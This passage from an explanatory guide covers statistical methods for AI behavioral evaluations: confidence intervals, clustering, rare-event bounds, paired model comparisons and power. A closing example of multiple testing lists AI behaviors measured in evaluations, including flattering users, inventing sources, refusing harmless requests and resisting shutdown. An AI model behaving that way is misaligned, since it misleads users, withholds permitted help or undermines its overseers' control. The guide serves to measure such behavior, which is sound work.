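The simplest remedy is to average the responses to each item and analyze the averages. In the fictional test, this gives 100 scenario rates with a standard deviation of 31 points. Dividing that by the square root of 100 gives the standard error of 3.1 points. Lin notes that when clusters are equal in size, this method is mathematically equivalent to a multilevel model, which estimates the variance between clusters and the variance within them together.

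The method also works when a cluster contains several items. *DiagnosticIQ* compared its top models using one score per rule instead of one per question. Treating the questions as independent had made the p-values about three times too small, and with one score per rule, none of the four closest comparisons was significant at the 0.05 level.

Items with more responses than others get more weight in an average over all responses. Keough's data include 433 extra responses from repeated runs, and 87 combinations of prompt, model and instruction appear five times each, so they had five times the normal weight in his averages. When he kept one response per combination, the increase in sycophancy from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 changed only from 0.74 to 0.78 points.

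An average is also more informative than a single yes-or-no mark for each prompt. The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal, and that for one of those prompts, about half of the sampled responses were judged this way. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that readers can't work out how often a user would receive a harmful response, because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses.

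Clustered standard errors are more convenient when clusters differ in size or when the analysis is a regression. They can also handle two kinds of cluster at once. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of how models adapt their political answers to the user, combined 116 survey questions with up to 2,700 biographical profiles. Answers can be related because they share a question or a profile, so the study clustered its standard errors by both. The large effects of ideology remained statistically significant, but several small effects of race and age did not.

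Resampling is useful when the result is a median or another statistic that isn't a simple average. In a cluster bootstrap, a computer draws 100 scenarios at random from the original 100, allowing repeats. It keeps all 20 responses to each scenario it draws and calculates the rate. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the rates form the confidence interval. Drawing single responses instead of whole scenarios would reproduce the mistaken standard error of 1.0 point. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, includes the cluster bootstrap.

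If items share templates, the bootstrap has to resample both templates and items. When each template has its own items, a nested bootstrap draws templates and then items within each one. When every scenario appears in every template, the bootstrap should draw templates and scenarios separately and use the responses for each combination drawn.

Whether to adjust for clustering depends on the quantity researchers want to estimate. *GYROval* cites work by the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues showing that the need to cluster depends on how researchers chose the sample and assigned the treatments, and cannot be determined from correlation within groups alone. For a fixed list of scenarios, the correct standard error is still 0.7 points, despite the intraclass correlation of 0.5.

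### Tests with three or four clusters

All these methods need enough clusters to estimate how much clusters vary. With too few, clustered standard errors tend to be too small. *GYROval* gives a minimum of about 50 clusters, citing the economists Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller. Lin considers conventional clustered errors risky below roughly 20 clusters, though this threshold depends on the intraclass correlation and on how unequal the clusters are. When the clusters are models and there are fewer than five, Lin recommends treating the results as descriptions of those models only.

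Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, had very few clusters because their test prompts came from only three groups of templates, or four for one of the models. They studied small open models called Pythia at an early stage of training. Given a prompt such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", these models tend to rate "John" as a more likely next word than "Mary", the correct answer. Dahiya and Blondin identified a set of attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text, that contributed to the error. Neutralizing these heads shifted the models toward the correct name.

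They measured the improvement in two ways for each of four models and calculated two intervals for each result. When they resampled items alone, all eight intervals were above zero. When they resampled templates and then items, the intervals were 1.4 to 3.5 times as wide and two of the eight included zero. For the largest model, the stricter measure of improvement had an interval of 0.07 to 0.21 with items alone and −0.06 to 0.40 with templates included.

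Even the wider intervals may be too narrow when there are only a few templates and differences between them are the main source of error. If three templates are resampled with replacement, the lowest-scoring one is drawn all three times in 1 of 27 rounds, or 3.7%. A 95% interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so it runs from the lowest template average to the highest. It misses the true average whenever all three templates fall on the same side of it. If each template is equally likely to fall above or below the true average, this happens a quarter of the time, so the interval's actual coverage is 75%. By the same reasoning, coverage is at most 87.5% with four templates and about 94% with five.

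The fictional test has the same problem when the evaluator uses the four templates from the earlier example, with rates of 17%, 21%, 27% and 31%. Resampling the templates gives an interval of 19% to 29%. Using the t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from few values, replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with 3.18 and gives an interval of 14% to 34%, twice as wide. Both intervals treat the 100 scenarios as fixed.

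Dahiya and Blondin reported both sets of intervals, which is sensible because the narrower ones describe the effect for the templates they used and the wider ones roughly indicate how it might change with other templates. Lin suggests corrected clustered standard errors as a further check when clusters are few, but they can't make up for a lack of templates. In a second experiment with six to eight templates, all four of Dahiya and Blondin's template-level intervals were above zero.

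### Whether a model is one participant

Some psychology studies give a language model the same questionnaire many times and analyze the answers as if each came from a different person. Lin (2027) argues in *From Prompts to Constructs* that 1,000 responses from one model are not 1,000 participants, because they all come from the same parameters and the same training. Treating them as separate participants inflates the effective sample size and makes the intervals too narrow. Lin's workflow paper compares a model that answers 40 prompts in one session to a person who reads 40 sentences in an experiment, which produces 40 observations from one participant.

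The review also gives the main reply to this argument, which is that responses may be valid independent draws from a model's output distribution if each comes from a new conversation with the same prompt and settings. Similarly, 1,000 tosses of one coin are independent, and they provide a lot of information about that coin but little about coins in general.

In *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, Milička (2024) takes the stricter view that repeating a prompt does not produce independent trials, even at a high temperature, because every response comes from the same distribution. This reasoning is mistaken, since draws from the same distribution can be independent, as coin tosses are. Milička's practical advice is still good. He recommends using prompts that are as varied as possible and generalizing only to the same model, with the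 same settings and similarly chosen prompts.

The two sides mostly disagree about which claims a study should make, and the claim determines which unit has to be independent.

| Claim | Independent unit | Number in the fictional test |
|---|---|---|
| How often model A gives way in one scenario | Response | 20 |
| How often model A gives way in scenarios of this kind | Scenario | 100 |
| How often language models in general give way | Model | 2 |

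Behavioral evaluations usually make claims about named models, and for these claims the number of scenarios matters most. Claims about language models in general are much harder to support. *GYROval* reports that with 11 to 20 models, tests designed to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. Models are also related to each other. Milička points out that developers train them on similar data, and that newer models learn partly from text that older ones wrote. Keough studied eight Gemini models and limits his findings to that family.

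## Computing intervals for small tests and rare behaviors

The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem. Under this theorem, the average of many independent observations roughly follows a normal distribution. The approximation is poor when a test has few items or when a behavior is so rare that even a large test finds only a few cases. Safety evaluations often have both problems, because expert-written items are expensive and the most serious behaviors are usually rare.

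### Where the usual interval fails

Suppose an evaluator runs a model once on each of 40 independent items, and the model shows the behavior on two of them. The estimated rate is 5%, and the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 40), or 3.4 points. The usual interval runs from −1.8% to 11.8%, although a rate can't be negative. In a 40-item test, the lower limit falls below zero whenever there are one, two or three positives.

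If none of 40 responses shows the behavior, the estimated rate and its standard error are both zero, so an interval computed from the standard error has no width. Such an interval implies that the model never shows the behavior, which 40 responses cannot establish.

Both faults arise because the formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate, which makes the standard error too small when that rate is near zero. If the true rate is 2%, 45% of 40-item tests will have no positives, and their zero-width intervals will exclude the true rate. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 55% of the time.

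Adding items improves the usual interval only if it also produces enough positives. Two positives in 2,000 independent responses still give an interval of −0.04% to 0.24%, which includes negative rates that are impossible.

### Wilson, exact and Bayesian intervals

The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. It keeps every candidate rate θ that satisfies

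(observed rate − θ)² ≤ 1.96² × θ × (1 − θ) / number of items

With two positives in 40, the interval runs from 1.4% to 16.5%. The observed 5% is 1.96 standard errors from each endpoint, if the standard error is calculated as though that endpoint were the true rate. The standard error is 1.8 points at 1.4% and 5.9 points at 16.5%.

The exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses the binomial distribution directly and contains every rate that a two-sided test would not reject. It includes the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever the true rate and number of items, but it is often wider than necessary.

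A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible rates before the test. The data turn the prior into a posterior, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the posterior. If the prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the posterior is

Beta(1 + number of positives, 1 + number of negatives)

Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in this interval. People often misread ordinary confidence intervals this way. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) extends the method to grades with more than two categories, such as refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. It recommends sampling responses until the interval is as narrow as the evaluator needs.

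| Method | Two positives in 40 | No positives in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | −1.8% to 11.8% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 1.4% to 16.5% | 0% to 8.8% |
| Exact | 0.6% to 16.9% | 0% to 8.8% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 1.5% to 16.5% | 0.1% to 8.6% |

### How often the intervals are right

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the usual interval by simulation. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%, simulated 200 tests of each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), and repeated the experiment five times. Even with 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the intended coverage at every size. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of these and consider the exact interval too cautious.

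The simulation favors the Bayesian interval because it drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval used as its prior, which guarantees correct coverage on average. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones.

In a separate check, Arawjo simulated tests with 12 true rates from 2% to 98%, most of them near one end of the scale. He also drew small random subsets from the results of large benchmarks and treated each full benchmark's score as the true rate. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate.

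| Items | Usual, simulated data | Wilson, simulated data | Usual, real data | Wilson, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 95.6% | 84.9% | 96.1% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 95.9% | 90.7% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 94.9% | 96.2% |

Coverage was much lower than these averages in some cases. At the worst combination of true rate and test size, it was 17% for the usual interval, 81% for a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior and 91% for Wilson's.

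The usual formula was accurate on average with 100 items in the real-data results, which partly supports its use. Bowyer and colleagues also accept it for benchmarks with thousands of items. With 480 positives in 2,000 independent responses, for example, the usual interval is 22.1% to 25.9% and Wilson's is 22.2% to 25.9%. But they argue that nobody can say in advance how many items are enough for the usual formula, because that depends on the data, and that the better methods are just as easy to use. These are good reasons to make Wilson's interval the default for independent yes-or-no scores.

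The fictional test needs a different method because each scenario's score is an average of 20 responses. For scores that can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, Arawjo recommends calculating the interval on the log-odds scale with the t distribution and converting it back, which keeps it between 0% and 100%. With 100 scenarios and a rate of 24%, the choice of method makes little difference for model A. The log-odds method gives about 18.4% to 30.7%, and the usual formula gives 17.9% to 30.1%.

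### When a test finds no cases

After a test with no positives, the most useful figure is usually an upper bound on the rate. The one-sided 95% bound is the rate at which a test would still find nothing 5% of the time. For 40 independent items it solves

(1 − rate)⁴⁰ = 0.05

which gives 7.2%. Dividing 3 by the number of items gives almost the same answer (7.5% here), a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three.

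Suppose model A had never given way in the fictional test's 2,000 responses. The upper bound on its average rate of giving way across the test's 100 scenarios would be 3/2,000, or 0.15%. This bound holds even if some scenarios are riskier than others, because for a given average rate, concentrating the risk in a few scenarios makes it less likely that the model would never give way in a test of all 100.

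A bound for new scenarios must also account for the chance that the test missed the risky ones altogether. If A always gave way in 3% of scenarios and never in the rest, a random sample of 100 would contain none of the risky scenarios about 5% of the time. Repeating each prompt would not reveal the missing scenarios, so the bound depends mainly on the number of scenarios and only partly on the number of responses.

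| Claim after no positives in 20 responses to each of 100 scenarios | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| Average rate on these 100 scenarios | 0.15% |
| Average rate on scenarios of this kind, if rates follow Wang's Beta distribution | 0.8% |
| Average rate on scenarios of this kind, with no assumption about how rates vary | 3.0% |
| Share of scenarios where A gives way at least 10% of the time | 3.4% |
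| Share of scenarios where A gives way at least 1% of the time | 16% |

The last bound is so high because a behavior that occurs at a 1% rate would appear in a set of 20 responses only 18% of the time. The 3% figure bounds the share of scenarios that produce the behavior often enough for it to appear in 20 responses.

All five bounds assume that the grader catches every case. If it catches only two thirds, as in Keough's validation sample, the first bound rises from 0.15% to about 0.22%.

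### Rare behaviors at deployment scale

A low bound can still allow many cases once a model is widely used. A rate of 0.15% would produce 1,500 cases in a million conversations. To show directly that a rate is below one in a million, an evaluator would need about three million independent responses with no cases.

Some researchers therefore estimate how likely each query is to produce the behavior, even if the behavior never appears in an ordinary test. They then use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample, to forecast how bad the worst query will be among a much larger number. If the queries are independent draws from one population, the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds a given risk level is

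1 − (share of queries at or below that level)ⁿ

Suppose one query in 10,000 has more than a 50% chance of producing a harmful response. An evaluation with 1,000 queries would include such a query only about 10% of the time, but a deployment with 100,000 queries would almost certainly include one. Evaluators can use extreme value theory to estimate the share of such queries even when the evaluation contains none, by extrapolating from the riskiest queries it does contain.

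*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used this approach to forecast risks in deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the evaluation. It gives no uncertainty estimates for its forecasts, and its tests changed only the number of queries, so they don't show what happens when users ask different kinds of questions. The paper suggests building evaluation sets from past usage or small trial releases, so that the queries resemble those the model will receive.

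*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested forecasts on 7,725 queries, 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. Risk estimates for a random 30% of the queries reliably predicted the chance of a very risky query among the other 70%. This is a fairly easy test if the split was by query, as the description suggests, because almost every request would have paraphrases in both groups. Holding out whole requests would better test whether the forecasts work for new requests.

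Evaluators can also search for prompts that trigger a rare behavior. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* describes this as a natural alternative that rests on different assumptions. A successful search shows that the behavior is possible, but not how often ordinary users would encounter it.

### The bootstrap with few positives

The bootstrap does not solve the problem of small tests, because it resamples the observed data. If all 40 responses are negative, every resample is too, and the interval again has zero width. With two positives, the bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 12.5%, which avoids negative rates but still ends well below Wilson's upper limit of 16.5%.

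Resampling whole scenarios accounts for related responses but has the same weakness. Suppose model A gave way in all 20 responses to one scenario and never in the other 99 scenarios. The bootstrap interval would run from 0% to 3%, while an exact interval for one positive scenario in 100 has an upper limit of 5.4%.

In Arawjo's simulations with yes-or-no scores, bootstrap intervals contained the true rate 69% of the time with 15 items and 91% with 100, about as often as intervals from the usual formula. On the real benchmark data, bootstrap coverage reached 95% at 100 items. Arawjo advises against the bootstrap for tests with fewer than 100 items.

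The bootstrap needs a large sample, even for medians and other complicated statistics, where it is most useful. Bowyer and colleagues tested it on the F1 score, which combines the share of a classifier's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. The bootstrap intervals were too narrow in small samples, while Bayesian intervals had about the right coverage.

### Pooling information across items

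When each item has only a few responses, a statistical model can use the other items to improve its estimate for each one. Suppose that model A's rates across scenarios follow Wang's Beta distribution, Beta(0.24, 0.76), and that A gives way in all five responses to one scenario. The raw estimate for that scenario is 100%. The pooled estimate is

(0.24 + 5) / (1 + 5) = 87%

For a scenario with no positives in five responses, the pooled estimate is 0.24/6, or 4%. Statisticians call this partial pooling, because each estimate moves part of the way toward the average. It makes estimates much more precise only when there are few responses.

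| Responses per scenario | Typical error of a scenario's own rate | Typical error after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.2 points | 21.4 points |
| 5 | 13.5 points | 12.3 points |
| 20 | 6.8 points | 6.6 points |

These figures assume that the evaluator knows the distribution of rates, which in practice has to be estimated from the same data. Pooling also can't make up for having too few scenarios.

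Pooling can also help estimate how often a model would show a behavior at least once in many attempts. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fitted a mixture of Beta distributions to five trials per task and got results close to those from 80 trials. The method depends on the assumed distribution being right for tasks with no positives, because five trials can barely distinguish a task with a 2% rate from one with a rate of zero. A task with a 2% rate produces no positives in five trials 90% of the time, but has an 80% chance of producing at least one in 80 trials.

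### NIST's mixed models

Keller and colleagues used generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the language models together. In its simplest form, such a model assumes

log odds of a correct answer = model's ability − question's difficulty

The question difficulties are random draws from a population, usually with a normal distribution. For a behavioral test, the same equation could describe a model's tendency to yield to pressure and how strongly each scenario pushes it to do so.

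On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model's estimates of generalized accuracy, NIST's term for accuracy on similar questions, were close to the simple averages. Its confidence intervals were the narrowest of the three methods NIST compared, followed by averaging several trials per question and then the simple average. Some of the improvement over the simple average therefore comes from running more trials, which doesn't require a mixed model. The rest depends on the mixed model's extra assumptions, and NIST claims the gain only for models that fit the data well.

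The estimated difficulties can also help evaluators find problems with a benchmark. A question that strong models unexpectedly miss is worth rereading because its answer key may be wrong. Chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 language models in the study. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models.

### HiBayES

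*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents a Bayesian framework from the UK AI Security Institute for data with several levels, such as responses within questions and questions within subjects. The paper recommends it especially for expensive agent tests with fewer than 20 data points.

The examples in the HiBayES paper do not show a gain in precision. The paper compares 95% Bayesian intervals with bars of one standard error and concludes that the conventional bars are too narrow. But a bar of one standard error on each side covers only about 68% of a normal distribution, so it should be about half as wide as a 95% interval. When both methods are used to compute 95% intervals, the results are almost the same. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions, HiBayES gives 44% to 49% and the usual formula gives 44% to 50%. On 6,768 reasoning questions, both give 83% to 85%.

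HiBayES changed the model's overall score because it placed the score midway between the two subject scores instead of giving reasoning more weight for having more questions. This is a choice about what the overall score should measure, and an evaluator could make the same choice by averaging the two subject scores.

The framework is more useful for data that a simple model fits poorly. Luettgau and colleagues ran four language models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts per task. On most tasks, the agents either passed every time or failed every time. A beta-binomial model, which lets success rates vary according to a Beta distribution, fit the results better than an ordinary binomial model. Behavioral tests with a high intraclass correlation are likely to have the same pattern.

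One of the framework's rules treats two language models as equivalent if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This is unsafe because a very small test can produce an interval wide enough to contain almost any other, which can lead researchers to mistake a lack of data for evidence that two models perform the same.

### Checking the assumptions

Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating results from the prior before the analysis to see whether they are plausible. They also recommend running diagnostics afterward to see whether the software has settled on a stable answer. The diagnostics check only the computation, so a badly chosen statistical model can still pass them.

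A posterior predictive check is better at finding a bad statistical model. The evaluator simulates new data from the fitted model and compares them with the real results. If model A had the same 24% chance of giving way in every scenario, fewer than one scenario in 100 would have no positives in 20 responses. Under Wang's Beta distribution, about 40 in 100 would. The evaluator can count these scenarios in the real data to see which assumption fits better.

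Evaluators can also compare statistical models by how well they should predict new data. Luettgau and colleagues do this with WAIC, a score that rewards good fit and penalizes complexity. A beta-binomial model that included reasoning effort scored better than a binomial model that left it out, and they took this as evidence that effort matters. But the models also used different distributions, which could explain some or all of the improvement. A cleaner test would compare the beta-binomial model with and without reasoning effort.

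The prior can strongly affect the estimates when data are scarce. In the comparison of coding and reasoning, the prior assumed that the two subjects would have very similar success rates. With thousands of questions, this assumption had little effect, and the estimates stayed far apart at 47% and 84%. But with only 20 questions per subject and scores of 45% and 85%, the same prior would pull both estimates close to their average of 65%. An evaluator with so little data should repeat the analysis with a wider prior and report both results if they differ.

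## Comparing two models and planning the sample size

Model A gave way in 24% of its responses and model B in 20%. For scenarios of this kind, A's 95% interval is 17.9% to 30.1% and B's is 14.3% to 25.7%. The overlap between the intervals doesn't establish that the test found no difference, though many readers would take it that way. Each interval describes one model's rate, not the difference between the two rates.

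If the two estimates were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

√(SE of A² + SE of B²) = √(3.1² + 2.9²) = 4.2 points

The 4-point gap would then be less than one standard error of the difference, with a p-value of about 0.35. Even in this case, checking whether the intervals overlap is the wrong test. If both models have the same standard error, a gap is significant once it reaches 2.8 times that error (1.96 × √2), but the 95% intervals don't separate until 3.9 times, where the p-value is about 0.006. Checking whether B's rate falls outside A's interval is too lenient, because a gap that just passes has a p-value of about 0.17. Separate intervals do show a significant difference, but when intervals overlap, the difference may or may not be significant.

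### Pairing the scenarios

The two estimates are not independent, because both models faced the same 100 scenarios. A scenario with an unusually persuasive objection tends to raise both rates, and subtracting one rate from the other removes most of that shared effect. The evaluator therefore calculates A's rate minus B's in each scenario and treats the 100 differences as the data. Their standard deviation divided by √100 is the paired standard error. Miller gives an equivalent formula, where r is the correlation between the two models' scenario averages:

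paired standard error = √(SE of A² + SE of B² − 2 × r × SE of A × SE of B)

| Correlation between A's and B's scenario averages | Standard error of the gap | p-value for the 4-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 points | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 points | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 1.9 points | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 points | 0.003 |

The fictional test has a correlation of 0.8. The interval for the gap between A and B is 0.3 to 7.7 points, so A probably gives in more often than B, though perhaps by very little. If the claim concerned only these 100 scenarios, the standard error would be 0.9 points and the difference would be beyond doubt.

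Readers can't calculate the paired standard error from two models' published intervals alone, because it also depends on the correlation between the models' item scores. That correlation varies by pair, so a single error bar per model can't replace it. For example, two versions of one model may agree on nearly every item while a third model agrees with neither. When scenarios come in related groups, Miller's clustered formula applies to the differences between two models' scores as it does to one model's scores.

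### Pairing and averaging together

Wang calculated how much pairing and repeated answers help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for typical models that solve about half of them. The last column gives the equivalent figures for the fictional test, where the averaged rows use 20 responses per scenario.

| Analysis | HumanEval: standard error of the gap | HumanEval: gap needed for p < 0.05 | Fictional test: standard error of the gap |
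|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one response | 6 points | 11 points | 5.9 points |
| Unpaired, averaged responses | 4 points | 8 points | 4.2 points |
| Paired, one response | 4 points | 8 points | 4.5 points |
| Paired, averaged responses | 1–2 points | 2–4 points | 1.9 points |

Combining pairing with averaging helps a lot because each removes a source of error that the other leaves in place. Wang found the same pattern when he used SWE-bench Verified to compare two models still in training. The gap between them was not statistically meaningful in an unpaired analysis. Pairing gave a z-score of 1.7, and also averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

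With enough repetition, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant, such as the gap between a model with a 60% chance of success on every question and one with a 61% chance. An evaluator therefore has to decide how large a gap matters, separately from testing for significance.

### A rule of thumb for published gaps

Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that most tests have a predictable level of noise. With one response per question, the paired standard error of the gap is roughly the ordinary standard error of a single model:

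√(rate × (1 − rate) / number of questions)

This is because two models' single responses correlate at 0.5 if the models have the same chance of success on each question and those chances follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution. Comparing two models instead of measuring one doubles the variance, and pairing then halves it, so the gap has the same variance as one model's score. A reader can therefore judge a published gap from the accuracy and the number of questions alone. For the fictional test with one response per scenario, the rule gives 4.3 points, close to the correct 4.5.

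Even on tests with correct answers, the rule underestimates the noise when models score near the guessing rate on multiple-choice questions, because their responses are then closer to independent. Wang's data include no behavioral tests, and his analysis doesn't adjust for related questions. Developers can train models to follow different policies, so one model might give way mainly on medical disputes and another mainly on political ones. If two models' rates were unrelated across scenarios, the standard error would be 1.4 times what the rule predicts, so multiplying the rule's figure by 1.4 is a sensible precaution when reading a behavioral result.

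### McNemar's test for one response per item

When each model gives one yes-or-no response per item, the standard paired test is McNemar's. Suppose the fictional test had kept only one response per scenario, with these results:

| | B gives way | B keeps its answer |
|---|---|---|
| A gives way | 12 scenarios | 12 scenarios |
| A keeps its answer | 8 scenarios | 68 scenarios |

The 80 scenarios where the models did the same thing reveal nothing about which one gives way more often. The test uses only the 20 where they differed:

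(12 − 8)² / (12 + 8) = 0.8

This gives a p-value of 0.37 from the chi-square distribution. The approximation is poor with so few disagreements, so *evalci* switches to an exact version when there are fewer than 25. The exact p-value is the probability that 20 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 8, which is 50%. This smaller test would therefore have given no evidence of a difference.

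*Maya a1* (2026) tested whether a model's answers stayed stable when the answer options changed order, and found a clear improvement over the base version. Of 951 items, 215 were stable only in the new version and 38 only in the base version, an improvement of 18.6 percentage points (interval 15.6 to 21.7).

In *ISOSCI*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) tested two models on 288 science problems with reasoning on and off, and found no significant effect. Qwen3 32B solved 21 problems only with reasoning and 20 only without it. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the counts were 8 and 9. Both p-values were 1.0, but reasoning may still have made a difference, because Qwen's counts are compatible with anything from a loss of 4.0 percentage points to a gain of 4.7. When Abdaljalil and colleagues combined results from several benchmarks, they found a small physics gain of 2.9 points (1.1 to 4.7) for Qwen.

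McNemar's test is unsuitable for the 2,000 responses per model in the full fictional test because it would treat responses to the same scenario as independent and require arbitrary pairs, such as A's first response with B's first. A t-test on the 100 scenario differences avoids both problems. So does a permutation test, which randomly reverses the sign of each scenario's difference thousands of times and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

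### Planning the number of scenarios

Power is the probability that a study finds a significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Before collecting data, the evaluator chooses the smallest gap worth detecting and uses Miller's formula to find the number of items:

items = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D + W of A / K + W of B / K) / gap²

The 1.96 sets the false positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. D is the variance across items of the difference between the models' true rates, and W and K are the within-item variance and the number of responses per item, as before. In the fictional test, D is 0.0277, W is 0.0912 for A and 0.0800 for B, and K is 20. To detect a 4-point gap, the evaluator needs

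7.85 × (0.0277 + 0.0046 + 0.0040) / 0.04² = 178 scenarios

| Responses per scenario | Scenarios to detect 4 points | Scenarios to detect 2 points | Responses per model to detect 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 976 | 3,903 | 976 |
| 5 | 304 | 1,216 | 1,520 |
| 20 | 178 | 712 | 3,560 |

Detecting a gap half as large requires four times as many scenarios. With its actual 100 scenarios and 20 responses each, the fictional test has 80% power only for gaps of at least 5.3 points. If the true gap is 4 points, the test has a 56% chance of detecting it, so the significant result involved some luck.

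Miller calculates in an example that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000. The correct number for his example is 727. He assumes a variance of 1/12 for each model and a correlation of 0.5, which make D equal to 1/12, but he mistakenly uses 1/9. The same error affects his example of a test with 198 questions, where raising the number of responses per question from one to ten should lower the detectable gap from 12.9 to 6.8 points, not from 13.2 to 7.5. His advice that repetition can make a small test much more sensitive still holds.

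Because a small pilot estimates these variances poorly, the evaluator should try a range of values. Lin warns researchers to base the calculation on the number of independent units, such as scenarios, instead of the total number of responses. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calculated that it needed 796 observations per condition to distinguish a rate of 50% from one of 57%, a figure it describes as an approximate benchmark. The calculation assumed independent observations, but the study used repeated measurements. The true requirement could be higher because the responses are related, or lower because the comparisons are paired.

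For McNemar's test, planning requires only the share of items on which the models disagree. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives the smallest gap detectable with 80% power as

2.80 × √(share of items with disagreement / number of items)

Models that rarely disagree are therefore easier to tell apart for a given gap. But the gap can't exceed the share of items on which they disagree, so some comparisons would need a larger gap than is possible. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has about 26 items per language. If two systems disagreed on 25% of them, the smallest detectable gap at its stricter 1% significance level would be 34 points, but the systems could differ by at most 25. *PolyRoute* is right not to rank systems within a language. On all 322 items, its top five systems disagree on 3.6% of items on average, and the smallest detectable gap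 is also 3.6 points, so one system would have to do better on almost every item where two disagree for the gap to be detectable.

Simulation can estimate power for a design with several templates, judges and groups of scenarios, which no simple formula covers. Card, Henderson and colleagues recommend this approach in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020). The evaluator writes a program that generates thousands of datasets with an assumed gap between the models and assumed variances, then applies the planned test to each dataset. The power is the share of tests that give a significant result in the direction of the assumed gap.

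### Why small studies exaggerate

An underpowered study often misses real differences and tends to overestimate the ones it finds. To reach significance, an estimate has to be about two standard errors from zero. When the standard error is large, only an overestimate can be that far from zero. The table assumes that the true gap between A and B is 4 points.

| Design | Standard error of the gap | Power | Average gap among significant results |
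|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios, 1 response each | 4.5 points | 15% | 11.0 points |
| 100 scenarios, 20 responses each | 1.9 points | 56% | 5.4 points |
| 178 scenarios, 20 responses each | 1.4 points | 80% | 4.5 points |

If researchers published only significant results, studies with the first design would make the gap look almost three times its real size. About 1 in 70 of those significant results would show the worse model ahead.

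Card and colleagues showed in 2020 that this was a common problem in research on language processing. Researchers then compared models using GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. On its three smallest tests, the average claimed improvement was well below the detectable gap. For one test of 147 items, the claimed improvement averaged 1.7 points and the detectable gap was 5.3. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the comparisons they collected had adequate power. They also warned against calculating power from the gap a study observed. The evaluator should use a gap chosen in advance for its practical importance.

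A significant result still has some value when power is low. The Association for Psychological Science's *Powerful Myths* disputes the widespread belief that such results are very likely to be flukes, which it traces to the physician John Ioannidis. A valid test has a 5% false positive rate whatever its power. The share of significant results that are false depends both on power and on how many of the comparisons involve no real difference, which is usually unknown. If half of the comparisons involved no real difference, about a quarter of the significant results from the first design in the table would be false, compared with 6% at 80% power. The exaggeration is a firmer objection to low power because it doesn't require an assumption about how many comparisons involve no real difference.

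### Testing many behaviors, prompts and models

An evaluator who compares models A and B on five behaviors with four templates each makes 20 comparisons. If the models were identical and the comparisons independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 64%.

The Holm procedure limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. The next is compared with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the findings. It multiplies 0.05 by each p-value's rank and divides by the number of tests, then accepts every result up to the largest p-value that passes. Suppose the evaluator compares A and B on five behaviors:

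| Behavior | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Flattering the user | 0.011 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Inventing sources | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Giving way to objections | 0.036 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Resisting shutdown | 0.30 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Two differences remain significant under Holm and four under Benjamini–Hochberg. The 4-point gap in giving way is significant when tested alone, but after correction it remains significant only under Benjamini–Hochberg. Holm suits claims that would be damaging if wrong, such as that one model is less safe than another, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits looking for behaviors to investigate further, where a few false leads are acceptable.

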